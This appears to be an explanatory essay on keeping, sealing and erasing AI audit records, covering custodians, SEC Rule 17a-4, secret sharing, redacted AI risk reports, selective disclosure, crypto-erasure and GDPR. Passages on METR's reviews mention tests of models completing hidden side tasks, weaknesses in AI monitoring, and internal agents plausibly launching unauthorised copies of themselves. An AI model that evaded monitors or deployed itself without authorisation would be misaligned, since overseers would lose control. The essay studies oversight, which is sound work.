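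Providers have recently become less willing to offer zero retention for their strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for a group of models that now includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, even for customers with zero-retention agreements, unless it expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts hoping that one gets past the safeguards. When customers reach these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stay with the cloud company as custodian. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice.

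Thirty days is a sensible period for catching hackers, but most disputes over loans, medical advice or hiring take longer to surface. A lender that wants the provider as a second custodian has to negotiate a longer period. Alternatively, the provider could keep only a hash of each request and each reply. With SHA-256 that takes 64 bytes per call, or 64 megabytes for a million calls, so storage is no obstacle. The lender would still have to keep the text, but the hashes would reveal any later change to it.

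### How much do extra copies help?

Suppose three custodians each have a 5% chance of losing a record before anyone needs it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three lose it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Independence is a demanding condition. If one of those five percentage points comes from an event that hits all three custodians at once, such as a fault at a cloud company they all use, the chance of losing every copy rises to just over 1%. That is 80 times the chance with independent failures, although each custodian is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth custodian on the same cloud would barely reduce it.

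Separate copies of a record are often lost for the same reason. If an entry is deleted from one copy, backup software that keeps the copies identical will delete it from the others. Three archives that each keep records for three years will discard a record in the same week. If the lender pays all three, they may all stop keeping its records when it runs out of money.

These probabilities apply to accidental loss. A lender that wants to destroy entry 2 will approach every custodian it knows about, so at least one of them must be able to refuse. One copy held by someone the lender can't instruct, sue or stop paying may protect the entry better than three copies held by the lender's suppliers.

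The usual objection to extra copies is that they create extra targets. This is a strong objection because a loan log contains incomes, bank statements and perhaps medical details. If each of three custodians has an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Brömme proposes keeping sensitive contents in the company's own storage and sending only hashes outside. This avoids most of the exposure, but the company can still delete the only readable copy.

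Encryption offers a middle course, but the key becomes a new weak point. If only the lender has it, the lender can make all three copies useless by destroying it. A method called secret sharing splits the key into pieces, so that any two of three custodians can rebuild it together and none can read the record alone. Using the same 5% for loss and for theft, and assuming that failures are independent, the options compare as follows:

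| Arrangement | Nobody can read the record any more | A thief can read the record |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy, with only hashes elsewhere | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Three full copies | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Three encrypted copies and a key in three pieces | 1 in 138 | 1 in 138 |

The encrypted arrangement protects against both loss and theft better than a single copy does. Compared with three full copies, it protects somewhat less against loss but much better against theft. That seems a reasonable trade-off for loan applications, while a log with no personal data or trade secrets could go to all three custodians in full. But the custodians must not all answer to the lender, because any two of them could destroy the record by discarding their pieces.

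### The rule for stockbrokers

US securities regulators require firms to keep records that may incriminate them. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which dates from 1948, covers broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. FINRA, the industry body that examines most of these firms, lists the retention periods in *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025). Firms must keep some core records for at least six years and others, including business communications, for at least three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

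Until the latest amendments, a firm with electronic records had to keep them exclusively in write-once form, according to the SEC. Since 3 January 2023, it has had a choice. The current text in eCFR allows either of these:

- Storage in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".
- A complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, with the identity of the person responsible where applicable. The trail must make it possible to re-create the original after somebody modifies or deletes it.

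The second option is stricter than an ordinary change log, because the firm must be able to restore a deleted file, not just show who deleted it and when. The firm must also have a backup system or some equivalent, which it may run itself. But the rule doesn't require anyone outside the firm to hold the trail or a checkpoint of it, so an administrator with enough privileges might be able to alter the record, the trail and the backup together.

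More unusually, the rule requires a written promise to regulators, signed by either a senior executive of the firm or an unaffiliated third party. The signer must have access to the records and be able to provide them, and promises to take reasonable steps to download a record for the regulator if the firm fails to produce it. The executive may name up to two other officers and three specialists to help, but remains responsible.

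Requiring a named person to promise access to the records helps with withholding, which hashes and locks can't prevent, because the firm then can't easily blame a technical problem or a departed employee. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) states that firms relying exclusively on electronic storage used to need this promise from an independent third party. An executive can now make it instead. The executive probably knows the systems better than an outsider and has more to lose personally, but may also be the person whose conduct the records would expose. For AI audit records, the older requirement looks like the better model.

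A traditional record-keeping service that stores a firm's records must promise to let the SEC examine them and to supply complete copies. It must also acknowledge that the records belong to the firm and hand them over if the firm asks, so a paid archive is less independent than it may appear. A cloud company can sign a weaker promise if the firm has its own access to the records. It agrees to help regulators "within its ability" and not to obstruct them, which presumably allows for encrypted files that the cloud company can't read.

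From 2022, the SEC and FINRA imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that broke this rule by failing to preserve business messages on some channels, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. Even an archive that works perfectly can miss important conversations if employees have them elsewhere, and an AI agent that uses an unlogged tool creates the same gap.

The SEC plans to clarify or narrow the phrase "business as such", which determines which communications a firm must keep. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that a proposal was on the agency's agenda for October. The storage requirements are in a separate part of the rule.

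A similar rule for AI agents would at least need to add access for customers. Rule 17a-4 gives access to regulators but not to customers, so without that addition a loan applicant would still have to persuade an official to ask for entry 2.

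## Who may see the records, and how does a sealed annex work?

Safe storage does little for the loan applicant if nobody lets her read the record. But the lender can't simply publish its whole loan log, which contains other people's incomes and the checks it uses to catch fraud. Different readers need different parts of it:

| Reader | What the reader would normally see | What usually stays hidden |
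|---|---|---|
| Public | Overall results, with a mark wherever something is missing | Individual cases and anything that would help an attacker |
| Affected person | The entries about her own case, including the policy version | Other people's data and the fraud checks |
| Customer | Records of the work the agent did for that customer | Other customers' records and the vendor's trade secrets |
| Outside reviewer | The full report and answers to questions, under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever the company chooses not to share |
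| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Material beyond its legal powers |
| Court | Whatever a judge orders, sometimes for lawyers and experts only | Privileged material, such as legal advice |

An outside reviewer may see more than a regulator does, but only while the company agrees. A court can force the lender to produce almost anything, but only if somebody sues, and usually years after the event.

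Companies give four main reasons for withholding material, and these reasons last for different lengths of time:

- Trade secrets: a competitor could copy a training method or a system prompt. The secret usually loses value as the technology moves on.
- Security: a description of a weakness tells attackers where to strike. This reason ends when the company repairs the weakness.
- Misuse: some details could help people build weapons or, in the lender's case, fake an application. They may stay dangerous for decades.
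- Privacy: the record describes people who never agreed to publication, and this reason can last for their lifetimes.

One secrecy period for a whole document will therefore be too long for some passages and too short for others.

### Sealing the annex

A sealed annex is the part of a report withheld from publication. Its contents are fixed by a hash when the report is published, and named people can open it on stated conditions. The term isn't standard; AI companies and their reviewers speak of "unredacted" versions and of non-public or confidential material. The procedure below combines established techniques and is stricter than the arrangements they usually describe.

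Suppose the lender publishes a yearly report on its loan agent. It wants to withhold part of a vendor's system prompt, an unrepaired weakness in the harness, the thresholds that trigger a fraud check and the histories of several applicants. It would take these steps:

1. Write the full report before deciding what to withhold.
2. Move the withheld passages into an annex, add a long random number r, and print the hash H(annex ‖ r) in the public version.
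3. Mark each gap where it occurs, with its rough length and the reason for it.
4. Encrypt the annex and r together, and lodge the encrypted file with a custodian outside the company.
5. Split the decryption key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it.
6. Publish the rules for opening the annex.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what the lender withheld. If the lender had hashed only an error rate between 0.0% and 20.0%, an outsider could hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number included in the hash, there are too many combinations to try.

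Marking a gap can reveal information about what was removed. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns the evaluator's staff that even confirming they lack access to something "reveals information by exclusion". A gap labelled "security" in a chapter on fraud checks shows readers roughly where the weakness is. The lender could use a vaguer label, but if it left no mark at all, readers would assume they had the complete text.

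The rules for opening might look like this:

| Who may ask | On what grounds | What opens | Time limit for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | A complaint about her own decision | The passage about her case | 30 days |
| Regulator | An open investigation | The whole annex | 5 working days |
| Court | A judge's order | Whatever the order covers | The date in the order |
| Anyone | The reason for secrecy has ended | The passage concerned | A date fixed at publication |

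Since readers may open different passages, the lender should give each passage its own key and hash. The lender keeps the original, so a regulator would normally ask the lender first. The annex is useful when the lender refuses, has gone bankrupt, or produces a text that someone suspects it has rewritten.

### Splitting a key among five holders

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method of secret sharing in 1979. It treats the key as a number and hides it in a curve. Take a toy key of 42, and let all the arithmetic use remainders after division by the prime number 97. The lender picks two more numbers at random, here 17 and 5, and forms the curve f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². Each holder receives one value of it:

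| Holder | x | Share f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer | 1 | 64 |
| Regulator | 2 | 96 |
| Archive | 3 | 41 |
| Consumer group | 4 | 93 |
| Lender's auditor | 5 | 58 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate the key, f(0). For the reviewer, the regulator and the archive, the formula is 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 41 = −55, and adding 97 gives the key, 42. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 96 fits their two points equally well. A real 256-bit key works the same way but can have up to 78 digits.

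If any three of the five holders can open the annex, three dishonest holders could open it improperly, and three refusals would keep it shut. If each holder had an independent 20% chance of refusing a proper request, about 6% of requests would fail. Requiring four holders would make leaks harder, but two refusals would then block an opening, raising the failure rate to 26%. As with extra copies, these odds assume independence, so at least three holders should be people the lender has no power over.

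### What a matching hash proves

When the holders open the annex, anyone who receives the text and r can recompute the hash to check whether the lender has changed the annex since publication. As with a log, a match is no evidence that the contents were true or complete. For example, the lender might have omitted a second weakness in its harness from the full report.

Until the sealed annex is opened, outsiders can't tell whether the encrypted file contains it. The lender could print a correct hash and lodge a file of random data, and nobody would notice until three holders tried to open it years later. An outside reviewer who has read the full report can rule this out on the day of sealing by recomputing the hash, decrypting the lodged file and testing the shares. Five holders form only ten groups of three, so the reviewer can test every group.

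The reviewer can also do what no hash can, which is to judge whether the company had good reason to withhold each passage.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR has done this several times for Anthropic. Its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which exists in two versions, covers a text with five redacted passages, each marked by a footnote in the public version. Anthropic showed METR the full text under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and METR assessed the redactions on four criteria:

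| Criterion | What METR asked | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What sort of material is missing? | Anthropic labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as public safety |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Mostly; one "intellectual property" passage was only commercially sensitive, and the "public safety" passage also concerned operational security |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest? | Yes in all five cases, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
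| Materiality | Does the missing text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The criteria come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions. Two of the withheld items mattered to the assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Claude Opus 4, and the other was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared this information with METR. Readers still couldn't check the numbers, but they learned what kind of evidence had been withheld.

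Redactions are only part of what the public doesn't see. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR didn't review whether each answer belonged in the public text. One answer was that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Another was that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than Anthropic had reported. The second answer made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

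METR was able to publish both answers. But the full report did not discuss them, so a sealed annex made from that report alone would have left them out. The annex should also include the reviewer's questions and the company's replies.

### Withheld evidence that changed the picture

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. Someone who had only the public version might reasonably have accepted the same conclusion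 but attributed too much of the low risk to the monitoring.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, notes that the specific weaknesses in the monitoring appear only in the unredacted version. Anthropic had a plausible security reason for withholding them, since a published list would help attackers and possibly also a future model that had the list in its training data. But METR's review showed the public that the monitoring was weaker than it looked without revealing how to evade it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

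As an internal check, Anthropic also gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to company messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and opened its review with a note about its own conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A check like this could catch an accidental omission that METR could not find from the report alone. It can't reassure anyone who suspects Anthropic of hiding something, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose what it could search.

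The widest gap so far concerns the speed of AI research. The public version of Anthropic's August report describes the speedup from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence fits the central estimate but omits the doubt, which readers needed in order to judge whether AI research had already doubled in speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning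 threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic and about fifteen interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they lack. But METR also wrote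 that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

### What four companies could remove

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, in which it concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

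No company had the right to approve the public report. Each got a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. This gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

METR acknowledges the remaining weaknesses. A company could withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the release of its information, so a fifth company might have taken part and left without readers knowing. Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says several interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because it depends on good relations with the companies, and it left out some unflattering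 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

METR's judgements about relevance may all have been sound, but a mark at every gap would have shown readers how many it made. Naming the participants at the start would have prevented any company from withdrawing unnoticed, although fewer might have agreed to a pilot.

### Does the reviewer keep a copy?

A reviewer who reads the full report but keeps no copy may be unable to prove five years later what it contained. It isn't publicly known whether METR, or any other outside reviewer of these reports, keeps a permanent unredacted copy.

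For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic shared the draft with a small METR team, which discussed it in a joint Slack channel and in comments on the document. Anthropic could probably have closed the team's access to the document. But METR later used non-public information from an earlier review when it assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the Opus 4.6 text with the five redacted passages as part of that information. METR may have kept a file, had notes or still had access to Anthropic's document, but it must at least have been free to use what it had learned.

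METR's confidentiality rules would suit a custodian in some ways. It has six levels of secrecy, uses codenames for unreleased models, limits access to the researchers on a project and encrypts some sensitive files so that only approved computers can open them. These rules are meant to prevent leaks, and METR's description of them includes no rule for how long METR keeps a company's report or whether METR must return it. METR presumably has the private reports for the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, since it wrote them.

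Newer arrangements give reviewers deeper access but may let them keep fewer documents. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. However, the six work on Anthropic's hardware and premises, so the documents they read will probably stay there. If METR published a hash of each confidential document it had relied on, it could later recognise a rewritten version without having kept the original.

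### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents. A developer may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

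SB 53 requires a developer to mark what it withholds, give a reason and keep the original for five years. But the developer keeps the original itself, and the law requires neither a hash nor an outside copy. A developer that rewrote a withheld passage in the third year would be unlikely to be caught unless a reviewer had kept the earlier text. Five years would also have been too short in Benavides v. Tesla.

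New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule in its RAISE Act. Developers would have had to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. They would also have had to show it to the attorney general on request, with only the redactions federal law required. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. But that definition doesn't settle how Illinois treats redacted text, so a developer covered by all three laws shouldn't assume that California's five-year period is enough everywhere.

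Arnold and Llerena worry more about what happens after a regulator receives the information. These laws require incident reports to contain little more than a date and a short summary, and some states restrict what their agencies can pass on from assessments of companies' internal AI use. A warning about national security could therefore stay in a state office in Illinois and never reach federal officials, who have more power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, so that companies can trust governments with secrets and agencies can share them with other officials who need them.

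### How much secrecy is justified?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some safety information secret because it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore offers evaluators deep access and asks them to publish reasoned conclusions with whatever evidence they can share. The commercial argument also bears on safety, because if published research methods helped every competitor move faster, there would be less time to solve the safety problems that the reports describe.

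Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the science of AI risk is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's verdict alone. AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who gain much less from fast AI progress than company employees do, and it lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

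Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will always require some redactions. METR's Hugging Face report, for example, described its methods but left out the prompts and code behind its analysis.

Evaluators may not be independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself has disclosed the social ties and, as Bot Mutiny reports, has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. But a reviewer that needs the company's permission to return next year is badly placed to decide alone how much the public may see.

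Anthropic and Cotra disagree less than it appears. Anthropic's case for withholding information is strongest for training methods and unrepaired weaknesses, while Cotra mostly wants evidence about how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work. The hard cases involve evidence that fits both descriptions, such as the measurements of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed in November.

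METR's materiality test is a reasonable way to decide what a company must disclose. If a reviewer finds that a withheld passage affected its conclusions, the company should have to publish a summary of the passage, as Anthropic did in 2025. If even a summary would reveal the secret, as METR found with some of November's redactions, the company should seal the passage and set a date for opening it. Until then, a sealed annex is a poor substitute for publication because scientists can't read it. But in a few years the commercial value of the redacted measurements will probably have faded, and other researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

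## How can part of a record be redacted or erased without hiding tampering?

A sealed annex keeps the information it hides, but sometimes the lender has to destroy information. Its loan log contains the applicant's date of birth, income and bank statements, and European law often gives people the right to have such data erased. A hash chain makes erasure difficult, because removing anything from entry 1 breaks every link from there on. But if the lender could erase whatever it liked, it could remove entry 2, which names the lending policy, and call the deletion privacy protection.

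Engineers get around this by putting hashes in the chain and keeping the data elsewhere. The lender can then destroy the data, and the hashes still show that it existed.

### Hashing each field separately

If the software hashes entry 1 as a single block, an auditor needs the whole entry to check it. The software can instead hash each field and then hash the list of results:

E1 = H(f1 ‖ f2 ‖ f3 ‖ f4)

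Here f1 to f4 are the field hashes, and E1 takes the place of entry 1 in the chain. Suppose the lender wants to show an auditor everything except the date of birth (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Field | What the auditor receives | Field hash |
|---|---|---|
| Application number | 20417 | c3d1, computed by the auditor |
| Date of birth | Only the hash | 8f26, supplied by the lender |
| Stated income | 42,000 | 17ab, computed by the auditor |
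| Time received | 3 February, 09:12 UTC | e590, computed by the auditor |

The auditor computes E1 from the four hashes and checks it against the chain. If the lender had changed the income or invented a hash for the date of birth, the two would not match. Engineers call this selective disclosure, and it works like a small Merkle tree inside the entry.

The lender could also use selective disclosure to hide the policy version in entry 2. The field names should stay visible so that the applicant at least knows what to ask for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets a useful goal that even partial evidence should put reliable limits on what the agent can have done.

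Free text is harder to divide because a name can appear anywhere in a conversation or a scanned letter. Someone has to find the name before redacting it.

### Why every field needs a random value

Hashing fields separately makes them easier to guess. A century has about 36,500 dates. A program that computes a million hashes a second, which is modest for a laptop, could try them all and find the one that produces 8f26 in less than a twentieth of a second. If the software had hashed the date together with an income of up to 200,000, there would be 36,500 × 200,000 = 7.3 billion combinations. The same program could try those in about two hours, which is still too short to protect the data.

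The remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to each field before hashing it, as the lender did for its sealed annex. Each field needs its own salt. If the income and the date of birth shared one, the lender would reveal that salt when it disclosed the income, and the auditor could then guess the date of birth.

The lender discloses a field by handing over its value and salt. To erase the field, it has to destroy both, because anyone who later found the salt could again try dates until one matched.

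If the lender sends the applicant the values and salts from her entries with the refusal letter, she can keep them as evidence after the lender erases its own copy. She can then prove what an erased field contained by hashing her copy and comparing the result with the log.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Deleting the stored data is often impractical because copies of entry 1 may exist in backups, in an outside archive and on write-once storage. Crypto-erasure avoids having to find them all. The software encrypts the contents before storing them and keeps the key elsewhere. When the data must be erased, it destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. The chain can still be verified, and anyone can see that the entry existed.

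For this to work on one applicant's data, those data need their own key. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event a separate key, though its purpose is to let an auditor read some events without the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch of events from one master secret, then derive each event's key from the batch key and the event's identifier. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't compute the others. The researchers concede that someone who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

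These derived keys are convenient for disclosure but unsuitable for erasure, because a lender that deleted one event's key could compute it again as long as it had the master secret. For crypto-erasure, the software should generate each key at random and store it separately.

Even then, nobody can prove that a key is gone, since the lender might have copied it. The applicant has to trust either the lender or an outside custodian that holds part of the key. A manager could also destroy entry 2 by deleting just 32 bytes, unless several custodians each hold part of the key.

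### How aiAuthZ erases old contents

Kodathala built erasure into aiAuthZ, the gateway that checks an agent's tool calls. When rows in its log pass their retention date, the software clears their encrypted contents, marks the rows as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the hash chain. It never deletes a row. Each row's hash covers the gateway's decision and a hash of the contents, but not the encrypted contents, so auditors can still verify the chain after the contents are cleared. Years later, they could confirm that the gateway had allowed a payment, but they couldn't read the message that led to it.

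Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the software deletes the encrypted data and keeps the key. A single master key protects all the sensitive contents, so destroying it would erase everything. Because the key survives, the company can still read the "erased" contents in any old backup of the database it has. Kodathala also describes the contents as unrecoverable, but the design doesn't appear to salt the digests, so someone could probably recover a short message, such as "approve" followed by an amount, by guessing it and checking the guess against the digest.

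### Recording the redaction itself

The loan log already has a fifth entry, which corrects the policy number in entry 2. If the lender now erases the applicant's date of birth, the software should add a sixth:

| Field in entry 6 | Content |
|---|---|
| Redacts | Entry 1, date of birth |
| Hash left in place | 8f26 |
| What the lender destroyed | The value, its salt and its key |
| Requested by | The applicant |
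| Proposed by | The lender's privacy officer |
| Approved by | An outside auditor |
| Time | 2 June, 14:05 UTC |
| Reason | No longer needed; no complaint open |

The checking software can then treat a missing field as redacted if it has a matching redaction entry, and as a sign of tampering if it doesn't. If the lender erased the date after a complaint and backdated entry 6, a checkpoint lodged between the claimed and actual dates of that entry would expose the backdating.

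The redaction entry must not reveal what was removed. "Erased supporting document" is usually enough, whereas "erased letter from a cancer clinic" would still reveal private health information.

### Proving that only expired entries are gone

When the lender deletes thousands of old entries at once, an auditor will want to know whether it also deleted a few that it should have kept. Crosby and Wallach proposed "safe deletion", in which the tree of hashes also carries labels that mark what the logger must keep.

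The label could be a retention date. Take four loan applications, A to D, and label each with the last year in which the lender must keep it. Each point higher in the tree gets the later of the two dates below it:

| Part of the tree | Keep until |
|---|---|
| A | 2026 |
| B | 2026 |
| C | 2031 |
| D | 2026 |
| A and B together | 2026 |
| C and D together | 2031 |
| Whole tree | 2031 |

The software includes the dates in the hashes. For each pair, it computes H(H(left hash ‖ left date) ‖ H(right hash ‖ right date)), so nobody can change a date later without changing the hash at the top of the tree.

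In 2027, the lender deletes A and B and keeps only their joint hash and its date. If an auditor asks for A, the lender shows the path from the top of the tree down to that pair. The path proves that nothing below that point had to be kept beyond 2026. The lender can't do the same for C, because every point above C has the date 2031. It can delete D if it keeps D's own hash and date.

The proof is reliable only if the original labels are correct. If the harness labels an incriminating entry "keep until tomorrow", the lender can delete it the day after and prove that the deletion was proper. Crosby and Wallach trust whoever submits an event to label it correctly, and auditors have to check the labels as well as the entries. The labels also can't change later. If an applicant complains in 2026 about decision A, the tree will still show that the lender may delete that entry in 2027, so the lender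 needs a separate list of entries under dispute.

Deletion can also make old checkpoints useless. Once A and B are gone, the lender can't produce proofs from the checkpoints it issued when A or B was the newest entry. Crosby and Wallach therefore want auditors to finish checking against those checkpoints before the deletion. Customers can protect themselves by regularly asking for a proof that links their old checkpoint to a newer one that will stay usable.

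### Who should approve an erasure?

The lender knows its data best, so it makes sense for the lender to propose redactions, but someone else should approve them. For routine expiry, the compliance officer who already approves deletions may be enough. If an entry could matter to a complaint, an outside auditor or the regulator should read the full text and check for open disputes before approving the redaction.

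A custodian outside the lender should keep the full version until the applicant can no longer complain and any open dispute has ended, even if the lender's staff can no longer read it. Otherwise the lender could erase the evidence shortly before the applicant complains.

An erasure request from the applicant herself needs particular care. She may ask the lender that refused her to delete her income without realising that this would destroy her evidence. The lender has an incentive to agree quickly. The approver should ask whether she intends to challenge the decision, and offer her a copy of the values and salts before anything is erased.

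### What European law requires

Suppose the lender operates in the European Union. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the applicant can demand erasure on several grounds, for example if the lender no longer needs her data or processed it unlawfully. The lender normally has a month to respond.

The two exceptions that matter most for audit records let a company keep data that EU or national law obliges it to process, and data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Both cover only what is necessary. A dispute over the lending policy would justify keeping entry 2 and probably her income, but perhaps not every page of her bank statements. Hashing fields separately lets the lender keep entry 2 and her income and erase the rest.

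The applicant can also stop an erasure. Article 18 lets her require the lender to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. Without her consent, the lender may then do little with the data except store them.

Whether a hash of personal data is itself personal data depends on whether someone can realistically connect it to a person. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymous data. According to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain* (2026), the board repeats that data are anonymous only if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. An unsalted hash of a date of birth in a named applicant's file is clearly not anonymous.

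It is less clear whether a salted hash is personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data may be personal for someone who can link them to a person but not for someone who can't. By that reasoning, the hash 8f26 is personal data for the lender while it has the salt, but may not be for a regulator that receives only the hash. Once the value and the salt are destroyed, nobody can use the hash to recover the date. But entry 1 still shows when application 20417 arrived, and if the lender can connect that number to the woman, the rest of the entry remains personal data.

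The EDPB also finalised its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that month. A blockchain is an extreme case of a log that nobody can edit, so the guidance is relevant to other audit logs. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* lists encryption and salted or keyed hashes among the ways to reduce the risk when a company can't avoid putting "some form of personal data" on a blockchain. (A keyed hash uses a secret key instead of a separate salt.) This suggests that the board doesn't think hashing alone exempts data from the GDPR.

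The guidelines are also cautious about crypto-erasure. Destroying a key makes the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption, which may eventually happen if the data stays on a blockchain forever. The lender would be safer keeping even encrypted contents off the blockchain and putting only checkpoints there. A single checkpoint covers thousands of salted fields, so it seems unlikely to reveal anything about one applicant.

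### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They alleged that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Users' conversations could show how often this happened, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, including ones users had asked it to delete.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. In its later filings, OpenAI didn't say whether it had done so or would. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered only future deletions, including any that a user requested or a privacy law might require.

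Wang refused to reconsider a few days later. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation and a "dangerous precedent". The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection was reasonable because many of the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit and expected their conversations to disappear. Segregating the preserved data limits who can read it but doesn't remove the risk of a breach.

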